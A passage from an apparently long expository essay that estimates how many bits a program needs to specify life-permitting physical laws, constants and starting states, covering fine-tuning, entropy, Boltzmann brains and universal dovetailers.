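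The order that life uses up has to come from the starting state. Under a reversible rule, a grid filled by fair coin tosses stays exactly as random as it started, so it has no order for life to use. Janzing proposed starting with half of the grid blank and half random, like a cold and a hot part of the universe. This would take a program only a few extra symbols. Some reversible worlds use up order very quickly, though. Janzing and Wocjan prove that in Schaeffer's automaton, the region one must prepare grows in proportion to the number of operations, so no fixed machine can keep working there forever, as a glider gun can in Life.

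### Control without minds

Flint conjectured that any pattern able to take control of a region much larger than itself and shape it at will must do so through something like perception, thought and action. Several commenters disagreed. itaibn0 argued that ash is much the same everywhere, so a single fixed strategy for clearing it would work across the whole grid. The machine would then need very little intelligence, though its designer might need a lot. Richard Ngo likewise thought that anyone able to build a stable AI there could probably build a much simpler system to draw the face.

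If they are right, a mindless replicator could fill a Life grid long before anything intelligent evolved. That would meet the requirement that life control its world, but not that beings with preferences do. Intelligence might still evolve among the replicator's descendants, as it did on Earth after microbes had lived there for more than three billion years. But that requires surroundings in which intelligence is useful. According to itaibn0, it is useful in our universe because there is so much variety between the smallest and largest scales, such as stars, planets and raindrops. A random Life grid has small debris and looks like a uniform haze from far enough away, at least until its inhabitants build something more.

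## What life-permitting laws and constants cost in bits

Our own physics is the only set of laws known to produce intelligent life, so the length of the shortest program for it is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to specify life-permitting laws, not counting the starting state. Nobody has written that program, but a few people have guessed its length. Physicists have also worked out how far some constants of nature could change before life became impossible, and these ranges can be converted into bits.

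### Estimates for known physics

People who discuss the universal prior often assume that our laws take a few hundred bits. A figure of 500 has circulated online for years, apparently as a guess. One reader suggested that it came from string theory, a candidate theory of all the forces. If string theory allowed 2^500 universes, 500 bits would pick out ours. But Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, gives the typical estimate as 10^500 or more universes, and picking out one of those would take at least 1,661 bits. The program would also have to contain string theory itself.

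Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) estimates that a program to simulate the universe would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. The estimate starts with gravity and the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. The equations fit on one line, and the constants bring this to about a page. Defining the symbols takes a second page, and basic mathematics, such as sets and complex numbers, takes a third. Hutter calls these numbers a rule-of-thumb guess, and warns that the combined axioms are probably inconsistent and that it isn't clear how to get from them to a simulation.

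| Estimate | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The circulating figure | 500 | A guess |
| The constants alone | 520 to 780 | 26 constants at 20 to 30 bits each |
| Hutter, shortest program | 16,000 | A tenth of ten pages |
| Hutter, plain program | 160,000 | Ten pages of code |
| Existing software for simpler equations, such as those of electromagnetism | 8,000,000 | About a megabyte of code |

The figure in the last row is far too high, because programmers write such software for speed and convenience. The figure in the first row is probably too low, because the constants alone would take up all of those bits if a program had to copy them all.

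Even 500 bits is about four times the 128 bits Xu allows for a Game of Life world with life. Hutter's 16,000 bits is twice the upper end of Xu's range, and a program of that length has a weight of about 10^-4816. If Hutter is roughly right, a toy world with life that took 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) to specify would have about 10^2408 times the weight of ours.

### How a range converts into bits

Adams counts 26 constants in the Standard Model when it is extended to give neutrinos mass. Nine are the masses of the six quarks, the electron and its two heavier relatives. Two describe the Higgs field, which gives these particles their mass, and four describe how quarks change into one another. Seven more concern neutrinos. The last four are the strengths of the three forces in the model and an angle related to the strong force. Writing one constant to six to nine significant figures takes 20 to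 30 bits.

A program that reproduces our world needs all these numbers, but most of them matter little to a program that only has to produce life. The mass of the top quark, for example, makes almost no difference to stars or chemistry. Adams cuts the list to seven: the masses of the electron, the up quark and the down quark, and the strengths of the four forces, including gravity. Each of the seven only has to fall within some range.

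Such a requirement converts into bits in the same way as the frequency of life in random soups. If life needs a quantity to lie within a fraction f of its possible range, and the program reads its binary digits from the random tape, meeting the requirement takes log2(1/f) bits. For example, if the quantity can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and life needs a value from 0.5 to 0.625, then f is 1/8 and the requirement takes three bits, because the first three binary digits must be 100 and the rest can be anything.

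For the universal prior, this is an upper bound on the number of bits needed, apart from the few instructions that read the digits. A program can always use the random tape, but sometimes it can specify a suitable value in fewer bits. In the example, it could use one half.

### The cosmological constant

The most famous case of fine-tuning is the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. If it were much larger, space would expand too fast for matter to gather into galaxies. Steven Weinberg derived an upper limit from this a decade before astronomers found that the constant isn't zero. Its measured value is roughly 10^-120 of the Planck density, the natural unit of density formed from the constants of gravity, quantum mechanics and light. If every value up to the Planck density were equally likely, f would be about 10^-120, and specifying a life-permitting value would take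 about 399 bits.

The limit is weaker if other quantities can change too. Galaxies form more easily when the early universe is lumpier or has more ordinary matter per particle of light. Adams estimates that such changes weaken the limit by a factor of about 10^21, which reduces the bits needed to 329. He also lists the smallest gaps between scales that a working universe can have, and these imply an even weaker limit of about 10^-80, or 266 bits.

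But the size of the vacuum energy has no lower limit. Adams says that a universe with no vacuum energy at all could be viable, and zero takes about as few bits to specify as any number. Even 10^-120 has a short description, as 10^100 does, and so does any tiny constant whose value life needs only roughly. Adams separates sensitive tuning, where a change of a few per cent has large effects, from hierarchical tuning, where a quantity must be far smaller than some natural scale but can vary widely once it is that small. He finds more of the hierarchical kind in our universe. Hierarchical tuning gives the most startling odds, but it can add almost nothing to a program's length.

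The cosmological constant may still add many bits to the program. Quantum theory gives the fields in empty space an energy, and a simple estimate puts it near the Planck density. Something must cancel it to about 120 decimal places. If the program has to include the cancelling number, it needs about 399 bits for it, unless the number has a short description. If the program can calculate the energy of the fields and subtract it, a few instructions may be enough, however long the calculation takes. Physicists don't know why the cancellation happens, so this constant could add anywhere from a handful of bits to about 400.

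### Quark masses and the strong force

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. If the down quark were much heavier, neutrons would decay inside nuclei and leave only hydrogen. If it were about a fifth lighter, hydrogen atoms would turn into neutrons. These limits depend on the up quark's mass. Adams finds that when the up quark is very light, the down quark's mass can range from 0.4 to 2.7 times its actual value.

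If every mass up to the Planck mass (about 10^19 times that of a proton) were equally likely, this window would be about 10^-21 of the range, and specifying it would take 70 bits. If the mass were instead equally likely to fall in any of forty powers of ten, specifying the window would take 5.6 bits. Adams leans towards powers of ten because the six known quark masses are fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Forty is a generous choice, about the number of powers of ten between the strengths of gravity and the strong force.

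The table applies the same assumption to Adams's other ranges. Several of them are minimum widths.

| Quantity | Width of the viable range, in powers of ten | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Up quark mass | 3 | 3.7 |
| Down quark mass | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| Ratio of electron mass to proton mass | 5 | 3.0 |
| Strength of gravity | 10 | 2.0 |
| Strength of the weak force | 6 | 2.7 |
| Strength of electromagnetism | 4 | 3.3 |
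| Strength of the strong force | 3 | 3.7 |
| Lumpiness of the early universe | 4 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary matter per particle of light | 6 | 2.7 |
| Dark matter per particle of light | 6 | 2.7 |
| Energy scale of empty space | 10 | 2.0 |

These add up to about 35 bits. The sum is rough because Adams finds most ranges by changing one or two quantities at a time, and values that work individually may not work together. It also leaves out the total density of the universe, which is a question about the starting state. The density had to be right to one part in 10^60 at the very beginning, which takes 199 bits to specify unless a process such as rapid early expansion brought it about.

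The number of bits needed to specify the strong force depends heavily on what one thinks life needs. Many authors required deuterium, a nucleus of one proton and one neutron, to hold together, because the Sun makes it on the way to helium. They also required that two protons not stick together without a neutron. These conditions allow the strong force to vary by only about 15 per cent, and requiring stars to make carbon the way ours do narrows this to about 2 per cent. Using the widths that Adams gives, specifying the force's strength takes 9.4 bits under the first two conditions and 12 bits with the carbon requirement, compared with 3.7 bits for his own range.

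Adams drops these conditions because stars can work without them. If two protons could stick together, nuclear reactions would run up to about 10^16 times faster, but the centre of a star would settle at about 1 million degrees instead of 15 million. If the usual route to carbon failed, a small change in nuclear binding could open another. He points out that tuning in an AM radio station requires setting the frequency to one part in 100, and that every range in his table is far wider than the whole radio band.

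In *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life*, largely a critique of a book by the physicist Victor Stenger, Barnes (2011) reviews the older literature and defends the claim that only a very small set of possible laws, constants and starting conditions permits intelligent life. Stenger (2012) replied in *Defending The Fallacy of Fine-Tuning* that about thirty parameters are usually presented as fine-tuned and that, apart from a few he treats separately, they are tuned at best to 10 to 20 per cent. If this means that a tenth to a fifth of each range would permit life, specifying thirty such parameters takes 70 to 100 bits in total.

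Both men could be right when the laws are written as a program. A program length of 100 bits corresponds to a probability of about 10^-30, which is very small, but 100 bits is also less than a hundredth of the length of Hutter's shortest program. On these figures, most of the length of our laws comes from the equations and the mathematics behind them.

### A universe without the weak force

If life is possible without some part of our physics, our laws are not the shortest that permit it. In *A Universe Without Weak Interactions*, Harnik, Kribs and Perez tested this by removing the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay and takes part in the Sun's fusion of hydrogen. They kept the other forces at their present strengths, along with the electron and the up, down and strange quarks, and dropped the other quarks and the electron's heavier relatives.

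The main obstacle to having stars without the weak force is that the Sun's first fusion step turns a proton into a neutron, which only the weak force can do. Harnik and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting the amount of ordinary matter per particle of light to about a hundredth of ours. The early universe then makes about as much helium as ours did and much more deuterium, which stars can fuse with protons. By their calculations, some stars shine for billions of years, make elements up to iron and scatter them in explosions. They didn't study planets or life, though they saw no insurmountable obstacle to either.

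Clavelli and White objected in *Problems in a weakless universe* that such a universe would probably not make enough oxygen, which water and DNA both need. The later *Universes without the Weak Force* (2018) supports the original proposal on most points, including its requirement that the universe contain about 100 times less ordinary matter. It is still unknown whether anything could live there, but a universe without the weak force seems able to have long-lived stars and ordinary chemistry.

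The world without a weak force that Harnik and colleagues describe should have a shorter program than ours. Its particle physics needs about seven or eight numbers instead of 26, which saves 360 to 570 bits if each number takes 20 to 30. It also avoids a tuning problem like that of the cosmological constant. In our world, quantum corrections should push the Higgs field's energy scale up towards the Planck scale, and keeping it at its observed value takes a cancellation to about 33 decimal places, or 110 bits if the program must supply the digits. Harnik and colleagues let the Higgs scale rise to the Planck scale, which removes both the weak force and the need for the cancellation.

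The equations might also become easier to program. Physicists simulate the strong force by putting its fields on a grid of points, and one programmer reported writing a simple version in a few hundred lines of code. The weak force is much harder to simulate this way because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and physicists have no generally accepted way to put such a force on a grid.

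Harnik and colleagues could not do the same for the cosmological constant. They argue that a universe with large structures needs a cosmological constant far below the Planck scale, whatever the values of the other constants. This requirement therefore looks firmer than the others, though a program that can set the constant to zero needs no extra bits to meet it.

### Who chooses the range?

Specifying a life-permitting mass for the down quark takes 70 bits or 5.6, depending on which values count as equally likely, and there is no physical basis for choosing between the two figures. Adams says the underlying probability distributions aren't known. Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup sharpen this objection in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument: A Sceptical View*. If a constant could take any value from zero to infinity, with equal probability for equal intervals, the probabilities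 could not add up to 1. Any finite interval, however wide, would get a probability of zero, so a very loose requirement would look as improbable as a very tight one.

Counting powers of ten doesn't avoid the problem. Life is possible however small the cosmological constant is, so if the scale goes down forever, nearly every power of ten on it permits life and the requirement adds no bits. Stopping the scale somewhere gives a definite number of bits, but the stopping point is arbitrary. *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (2017) argues instead that the ordinary methods for testing physical theories can make the improbability of our universe rigorous. Physicists also disagree about what explains the values of the constants. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), which had 1,675 respondents, the most common answer was that the values are brute facts, and 26 per cent chose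 it.

The objection that there is no measure has less force here than in arguments about God or other universes, because the universal prior supplies one. This prior gives more weight to zero, one half and 10^-120 than to typical numbers of the same size, though how much more depends on the universal machine.

A constant can also follow from the laws or from other constants. The Standard Model takes electric charges as inputs, but it gives infinite answers unless the charges satisfy certain equations, which force them into simple ratios. A program therefore doesn't have to specify the exact balance between the proton's charge and the electron's to many digits. Some theories, which have no experimental evidence yet, propose that the strengths of three of the forces become equal at high energy. If so, the strength of electromagnetism also has to lie in a narrow range near its actual value.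 Each relation of this kind removes a number from the program, though the program may then need a longer law.

Some laws might produce many regions with different constants. In string theory, specifying our region takes 1,661 bits or more, so Hutter thinks a program based on string theory would be about as long as one based on the Standard Model, even though string theory is more elegant. A program that lets every region develop doesn't need those bits, and its world contains life if any region permits it. The bits matter again in working out how much of the program's weight belongs to the living regions, because that depends on how the weight is divided among all the regions.

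### The form of the laws

Most work on fine-tuning keeps our equations and changes the numbers in them. Burov and Tsvelik (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology*, argue that the equations do most of the work. They use a formula by Thomas Cover for the chance that N randomly chosen conditions can all hold when there are v quantities to adjust:

P = 2^-(N - 1) × the sum, for k from 0 to v - 1, of the number of ways to choose k things from N - 1

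If there are no more conditions than quantities, a solution always exists. If there are twice as many conditions as quantities, the chance of a solution is one half, and it falls quickly as more conditions are added. One published diagram shows nine conditions on the two light quark masses. If only those masses can vary, the chance of a solution is 9/256, or 0.035, which is 4.8 bits.

Chemistry is a more extreme case. For light atoms, the ratios of bond strengths and the shapes of molecules hardly depend on the constants. They follow from the basic equation of quantum mechanics, the electrical force between charges and the rule that no two electrons can share a state. Burov and Tsvelik count 28 kinds of bond among hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and estimate that life requires them to meet about 100 conditions. The only adjustable quantity is the temperature relative to the energy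 of the bonds, so the formula gives 2^-99, or 99 bits. If any four of the roughly 100 stable elements could replace these four, the probability rises by a factor of about a million and the figure falls to 79 bits.

These 79 bits are an estimate of how rarely other equations would do as well as ours. They don't add to the length of our own program, which already contains the equations. Even on that estimate, if there were 2^100 different laws with 100-bit descriptions, about two million of them would pass. But the estimate probably makes suitable laws look too rare, because it treats the 100 conditions as independent, whereas a few equations determine all the bonds. Burov and Tsvelik reply that this dependence doesn't guarantee a match with what biology needs. But they take those needs from life on Earth, which evolved to use the bonds available, and life under other laws could have different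 needs.

Cellular automata have rule tables instead of tunable constants, so the same conversion applies to the fraction f of rules that permit life. Rules like the Game of Life have an 18-bit table, so specifying a suitable one takes at most 18 bits, if one exists. A continuous constant has no such limit, because its life-permitting range could be arbitrarily narrow. Specifying a rule that supports a small glider took 9.3 bits. For evolved life, f is unknown and may be zero.

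The fine-tuning results are therefore weak evidence about short programs. They show that many worlds with our equations and different constants would be lifeless, but the programs for those worlds are about as long as ours. The weakless universe suggests that a somewhat simpler world could still have stars and chemistry, but its physics is also close to ours. If Hutter's guess is right, the program for our laws is nearly 16,000 bits longer than Xu's 128-bit budget, and physicists have barely studied the worlds whose programs fall between those lengths.

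## What the starting state costs, and the Boltzmann brain problem

The program has to specify a world's starting state as well as its laws. Our own universe seems to have begun in an extremely rare kind of state. But a rare state can still have a very short description, as a blank page does among all the possible ways of covering a page with ink. So the rarity of our starting state doesn't by itself rule out a short program for a world like ours.

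### Entropy and the Past Hypothesis

In physics, a microstate is the exact arrangement of everything in a system. A macrostate is a collection of microstates that look alike from outside, such as all the ways for a gas to fill a box evenly. In the nineteenth century the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann defined entropy as the logarithm of the number of microstates, W, in a macrostate:

S = k log W

The constant k only sets the units. With k = 1 and base-2 logarithms, entropy is in bits. *You are not a Boltzmann Brain* (Norton, 2022) gives the example of a box of 10^24 gas molecules that move independently. The chance that all of them are in the left half at once is one in 2^(10^24), so squeezing the gas into that half lowers its entropy by 10^24 bits.

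The entropy of a closed system almost always rises, because nearly all microstates belong to high-entropy macrostates. But the known laws of motion work almost the same way forward and backward in time, so the same counting applies to the past. If all we know is that a glass of water contains a half-melted ice cube, the counting implies that the ice was probably more melted a minute ago, just as it will probably be a minute from now.

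Physicists usually block this absurd conclusion by postulating that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Boltzmann suggested this in the 1890s, and according to *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020), the philosopher David Albert coined the name "Past Hypothesis" in 2000. In *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, Chen (2020) would include the postulate in the fundamental theory of physics. A program has to contain the postulate whether it is a law or a fact about the beginning, so the distinction doesn't affect the program's length.

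The physicist Roger Penrose estimated how special the early universe was. It was smooth, with variations of only about one part in 100,000. A smooth gas in a box has high entropy, but gravity pulls matter into clumps, so on cosmic scales clumped states vastly outnumber smooth ones. *On a Quantum Weyl Curvature Hypothesis* (Kiefer, 2021) explains Penrose's method. Nobody has a general formula for the entropy of a gravitational field, but there is one for a black hole, so he imagined all the matter in the observable universe in a single black hole, which would have an entropy of about 10^123. The number of microstates grows exponentially with entropy, so smooth beginnings make up about one part in 10^(10^123) of the possibilities. *On Black Hole Thermodynamics, Singularity, and Gravitational Entropy* (2022) gives the same figure.

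Kiefer's updated calculation puts the maximum entropy at 2.9 × 10^122. Today's universe has an entropy of about 10^103, mostly in giant black holes, which is too little to affect the ratio. These numbers rest on a formula whose statistical meaning nobody has yet worked out. If they are taken at face value, a program that had to encode the full improbability of the starting state would need between 4 × 10^122 and 3 × 10^123 bits.

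### Why a rare start can take few bits

A 1,000 by 1,000 grid has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but a program needs only a few symbols to specify the one in which every cell is dead. Entropy depends on how many states look alike, while description length is the length of the shortest program that produces a particular state.

A typical microstate takes about as many bits to describe as its macrostate has entropy. A typical state near maximum entropy therefore has an enormous description, and a low-entropy state always has a much shorter one. So Penrose's number shows how much longer the description of a typical state would be, not how many bits a program needs to specify the starting state.

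*Conformal Methods in General Relativity with application to Conformal Cyclic Cosmology* (2021) pictures a Creator who has to hit Penrose's tiny target with a pin. This picture assumes that all states are equally likely, whereas the universal prior favours states with short descriptions. Penrose himself proposed a starting state with a short description, in which the Weyl curvature (the part of space-time curvature that can exist without matter) is zero. Kiefer offers a quantum version in which the ripples of the early universe start in their lowest-energy state, which has no entropy and can be described by a one-line equation. Both proposals are still conjectures.

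Similarly, tuning the total density of the universe at random would take 199 bits, but the required value is the one at which space is flat. Exact flatness is a simple condition, so a program can specify it from the start in a few bits.

The starting state must vary from place to place, however. If every cell of a grid starts in the same state, every cell also has the same neighbourhood, so they all change together and the grid stays uniform forever.

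### Three ways to start a world

A program can write out a small pattern, a seed, on an otherwise blank grid. This takes as many bits as the shortest description of the pattern. Christiano points out that the program can also easily refer later to the spot where the seed began.

The program can instead fill the grid with the output of a short generator. The binary digits of pi, for example, look random in every test people have tried, yet a small program can produce any number of them. Such a program has a single history, which either contains life or doesn't. If a fraction f of random grids leads to life and the generator behaves like a random source, we can number variants of the generator and try them in order. The first success should come at around number 1/f, which takes about log2(1/f) bits to write down.

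The program can also read the starting state from the random tape. Suppose that the part which sets up the laws and the grid is n bits long, and that it then reads one random bit for each of N cells. Any particular starting grid has a weight of 2^-(n + N). If a fraction f of the 2^N possible grids leads to life, the combined weight of those grids is

f × 2^N × 2^-(n + N) = f × 2^-n = 2^-(n + log2(1/f))

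Each random bit makes an individual program longer, but it also doubles the number of programs that do the same job. N therefore cancels out, and life requires log2(1/f) extra bits whether the program fills a hundred cells or 10^100.

The ripples in our early universe can come from random bits on the tape in this way, while a short rule supplies the smooth background. If almost any arrangement of ripples leads to galaxies, f is close to 1 and the details add almost nothing to the program's length. The program still has to set the typical size of the ripples, which took 3.3 bits on Adams's range.

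### A thousand-cell pattern in a random field

The fraction f depends on the size of the grid. Suppose life develops only from one particular pattern of 1,000 cells, live and dead. Random bits produce this pattern at any given place with probability 2^-1000, or about 10^-301. A larger grid is more likely to contain the pattern somewhere, but a program that has to specify its location then needs more bits to do so.

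| Places in the random field | Bits for the pattern to occur | Bits to say where it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2^500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2^990 | 10 | 990 |
| 2^1000 | 0.7 | about 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 0 | about 1,000 |

In an unlimited field every finite pattern occurs somewhere, so a program needs no extra bits to make it occur. Specifying where a 1,000-bit pattern occurs still takes 1,000 bits, as many as writing it out. An unlimited field makes the premise that some short program contains life much easier to satisfy, because the program doesn't have to locate that life. A program that has to read something from the life needs all 1,000 bits to locate it, unless the life spreads.

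In two dimensions, the copies lie about 2^500 (3 × 10^150) cells apart. If each produced a civilisation that advanced one cell every 10,000 ticks, neighbouring civilisations would meet after about 2 × 10^154 ticks. From then on, almost any place would be inside a civilisation's territory, so specifying a location would take no extra bits.

But a real pattern would also need empty space around it, which a program can describe in very few bits but which is very unlikely to arise by chance. Writing out the linear propagator on a blank grid takes roughly 300,000 bits, whereas locating a copy in a random field with enough empty space for one cycle would take about 3 × 10^16 bits.

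### Reversible and irreversible worlds

A reversible rule never merges two states, so a set of states can't shrink as it evolves. If one macrostate contains 2^100 microstates and another contains 2^60, at most one in 2^40 of the first macrostate's microstates can be in the second at any given later moment. A world that begins in a typical high-entropy state therefore stays disordered, apart from rare fluctuations. So a reversible world with life needs something like the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a low-entropy state. Janzing's half-blank, half-random start is a simple version of it.

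The Game of Life doesn't need such a start, because it is irreversible, meaning that different states can lead to the same one. For example, a grid with a single live cell turns blank wherever that cell is. If fair coin tosses fill the grid, each cell starts with one bit of entropy. Of the 512 arrangements of a cell and its neighbours, 140 make the cell live at the next tick. After one tick, 27 per cent of cells are therefore live, and the entropy is at most 0.85 bits per cell. Once the grid has settled into mostly stable and repeating patterns, about one cell in 35 is live. The entropy is then at most 0.19 bits per cell, so the rule has removed at least four-fifths of it.

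An irreversible rule makes life easier to start in one way, since the program can read random bits for its starting state. But the same rule erases useful structures as readily as debris, and a settled region stays settled until something hits it. Life in such a world needs continuing activity, and an orderly start doesn't guarantee that either.

### The coffee automaton

In a reversible world the start is simple and the end is uniformly mixed, so anything interesting has to happen in between. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, studied this with a model of cream mixing into coffee on a square grid, with the cream starting in the top half and the coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program picked a neighbouring pair of unlike particles at random and swapped them.

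Aaronson and colleagues needed to distinguish disorder from interesting structure. They estimated entropy by compressing the whole grid with an ordinary file-compression program and measuring the file size. For complexity, they first blurred the grid by averaging nearby cells and sorting the averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed), then compressed the result. Random speckle makes the first file large, but the blurring removes it from the second.

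The estimated entropy rose throughout. The estimated complexity rose while tendrils of cream reached into the coffee, then fell as the mixture became even. Its peak was proportional to the width of the grid, and the time to reach the peak was proportional to the number of cells, so the peak came about four times as late in a grid twice as wide. If this continues at larger sizes, a program needs only a few extra symbols to give a reversible world a very long middle period.

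The method can also show complexity where there is none. Aaronson and colleagues ran a second version, in which the cream particles moved independently and could share a cell, and complexity seemed to rise and fall as before. The rise disappeared when they used seven levels instead of three and smoothed out small differences within each row. They also proved that the blurred picture in this version can always be described with the grid's size, the time and a few more bits. In the version where particles block one another, the rise survived the correction. But a compressed file gives only an upper limit on description length, and nobody has proved that the complexity rises.

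The model illustrates that a simple start and a simple rule, with random bits from the tape, can produce temporary structure that no part of the program describes. The structure it produces, tendrils of cream, is still very far from replicators.

### Observers by accident

A world near equilibrium still fluctuates, and if it runs forever, even very unlikely fluctuations will happen. The probability that entropy falls by an amount ΔS is roughly e^-ΔS, so small dips are far more common than large ones. Boltzmann once suggested that our whole region of the universe might be such a dip. In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington objected that if we owed our existence to a fluctuation, we should expect to find ourselves in the smallest one that could produce us, surrounded by chaos. The smallest fluctuation that could produce a thinking observer would be a lone brain with false memories, which physicists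 now call a Boltzmann brain.

In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) estimated how many Boltzmann brains would form. Making a brain from the thin, cold radiation of the far future would lower the entropy by about 10^66, so brains would appear at a rate of about e^-(10^66). Practically none would form in a universe that lasted only as long as ours has so far, but about e^(10^122) would form in one that lasted e^(10^122) seconds, compared with at most 10^124 observers who evolved. Our own universe may produce such brains, since empty space with a constant vacuum energy never cools to absolute zero. Carroll notes that it may not, however, because empty space may settle into a quantum state in which nothing really fluctuates, or decay into something else before any brains form.

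Carroll thinks we can't rule out being random fluctuations by observing that we aren't brains floating in space, because fluctuations also produce people with arms, offices and telescopes. In an endless fluctuating universe, most observers with exactly our evidence would have arisen by chance. He rejects theories that predict such a universe because anyone who believes one must also believe that their knowledge of physics came from a fluctuation, which removes their reason for believing the theory. In his words, the theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". He therefore recommends giving them a prior probability of practically zero.

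Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that the theories are unstable in this way but sees no need for a special principle. He thinks it is enough to use ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which compares how probable our observations are under each theory. Norton's "batty brains" example supports this. A brain that formed by accident could remember the sun rising on any combination of the past 365 days, and only one of the 2^365 combinations has it rising every day. Orderly memories like ours would therefore be very rare among accidental brains. But this counts against the theories only if we should reason as if we were randomly chosen observers. If a theory only has to predict that somebody has our memories, a theory with an endless universe easily does so.

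Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, doubt that such arguments can settle the matter. They treat the entropy of the universe as a random process whose statistics are the same at all times and in both directions of time. To get a history from this process, we must specify the entropy at one or more moments. If we specify only today's low entropy, we get the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, in which entropy was higher in the past and we arose from a random fluctuation. If we specify only a low entropy at the Big Bang, we get the Past Hypothesis and a normal history. Wolpert and colleagues show that the two hypotheses have the same form and differ only in the moment at which the entropy is specified.

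Wolpert and colleagues also describe a version in which entropy was lowest in the year 1000. All our experiments since then would be genuine, so Carroll's objection wouldn't apply, but everything before 1000 would be an illusion. If we specify the entropy both today and at the Big Bang, suitable values rule out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. But our evidence about the Big Bang consists of records, and we trust records because we already assume that entropy was lower in the past. Wolpert and colleagues take no side, and say that the choice has to come from prior probabilities because physics can't settle it.

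The universal prior does supply one. A program computes forward from its first step, and a simple first step takes few bits. To make today the low point, a program would have to write out today's state in full or find today's fluctuation in an immense equilibrium. By the arithmetic of the 1,000-cell pattern, finding one accidental brain takes more than 10^66 bits. Finding an evolved observer takes far fewer. On Carroll's round numbers, the observable universe has a volume of 10^78 cubic centimetres and an age of 10^18 seconds, so about 319 bits are enough to pick out one cubic centimetre during one second. All the accidental brains together occupy about one part in e^(10^66) of the places and times, so they have negligible weight unless some short instruction happens to find them. Müller's *Law without law* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from his own theory, in which a version of this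 prior determines what an observer will see next. In that theory only the observer's present state matters, so the number of accidental copies elsewhere is irrelevant.

### A momentary brain controls nothing

Christiano's claim is about beings that pursue goals and come to control most of their world, so the number of observers matters less here than it does in cosmology. A brain that lasts for a moment in empty space controls nothing, and adding such brains to a world doesn't make its program shorter or increase its weight. Whole civilisations could also form by accident and might control a region for a while, but they would be far rarer than brains, and each would return to equilibrium.

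In a world that runs down, living things may not control most of what happens over its whole history. A finite grid under a reversible rule must eventually return to its starting state, so if life evolved the first time, it will evolve again in every cycle. But the cycle may be so long that living periods fill almost none of it. The program can still refer to the first living period with little extra code, because that period comes near the beginning. On an unlimited grid, matter can spread out forever and the grid may never return to its starting state, which is one of Norton's objections to the argument for Boltzmann brains.

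His other objection applies in the Game of Life. The usual argument that a brain could form runs a brain's decay backwards, but Life's rule can't run backwards. If Life can support a thinking machine at all, though, an unlimited random field contains complete ones with false memories at the first tick, before anything has evolved.

Which kind of mind is more common depends on how many cells each kind needs. If a seed for evolution takes 1,000 cells and a ready-made mind takes a billion, seeds are about 2^(10^9) times as common, the opposite of our universe, where a brain is a far smaller fluctuation than a Big Bang. But if the seed needs empty space around it for a million ticks, it takes a patch of about 4 × 10^12 cells, and ready-made minds that need no such protection are far more common. The ready-made minds would soon fall apart in the debris, and so would the seeds' descendants unless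 they had learned to live in it.

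## Programs that run every program

An unlimited random field contains every finite pattern. Similarly, a short program called a universal dovetailer runs every program there is. If any program contains evolved life, the dovetailer does too, so it is easy to show that a short program contains life. It is much harder to say how much of the dovetailer's weight belongs to that life.

### A schedule that reaches everything

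A computer can't run every program by finishing each one before starting the next, because many programs never halt and it would get stuck on the first of those. It also can't start by running the first step of every program, because there are infinitely many programs and it would never reach a second step.

The dovetailer works in rounds and brings in one new program each time:

| Round | Programs that advance one step | Total steps so far |
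|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 to 100 | 5,050 |

After round 100, program 1 has run for 100 steps and program 60 for 41. Program k takes its t-th step in round k + t - 1, so every step of every program eventually runs. The billionth program takes its billionth step after about 2 × 10^18 steps across all programs.

The dovetailer's code is short because the list of programs is every string of 0s and 1s in order of length. If a program needs a random bit, the dovetailer continues it twice, once with a 0 and once with a 1. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, gives nearly the same schedule and credits the universal dovetailer to the logician Bruno Marchal.

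### Schmidhuber's Great Programmer and Marchal's travellers

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe on one big computer. He counts a universe as computable if it changes in discrete steps and its state at each step takes a finite number of bits. He argues that computing all of them takes less information than computing one. Almost all histories have no short description, so a program for a single history with random-looking events has to contain those events, while the program that runs every universe does not.

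He expects some of these universes to contain what humans would call life, though the Great Programmer might not be able to recognise it. The inhabitants can't tell how long the computer takes between two ticks of their world. Some may write dovetailers of their own.

Marchal also relies on inhabitants being unable to notice delays. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004), he assumes that a person would survive the replacement of their brain by a suitable computer. Suppose a machine scans a traveller in Brussels, destroys the original and builds one copy in Washington and another in Moscow. Before the scan, the traveller should give a probability of one half to waking up in each city. If the machine waits a year before building the Moscow copy, the copy can't notice the wait, so Marchal keeps the probability at one half. He argues that it also makes no difference if the copies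 wake up in simulations.

A dovetailer that ran forever would produce each person's present state infinitely often, with every computable continuation. What the person sees next would depend on the relative weights of these continuations. Marchal concludes that physics must reduce to a measure over all computations, meaning a rule that assigns them weights. He doesn't define this measure, which we would need to divide a dovetailer's weight among the computations it runs.

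### Why existence is nearly trivial

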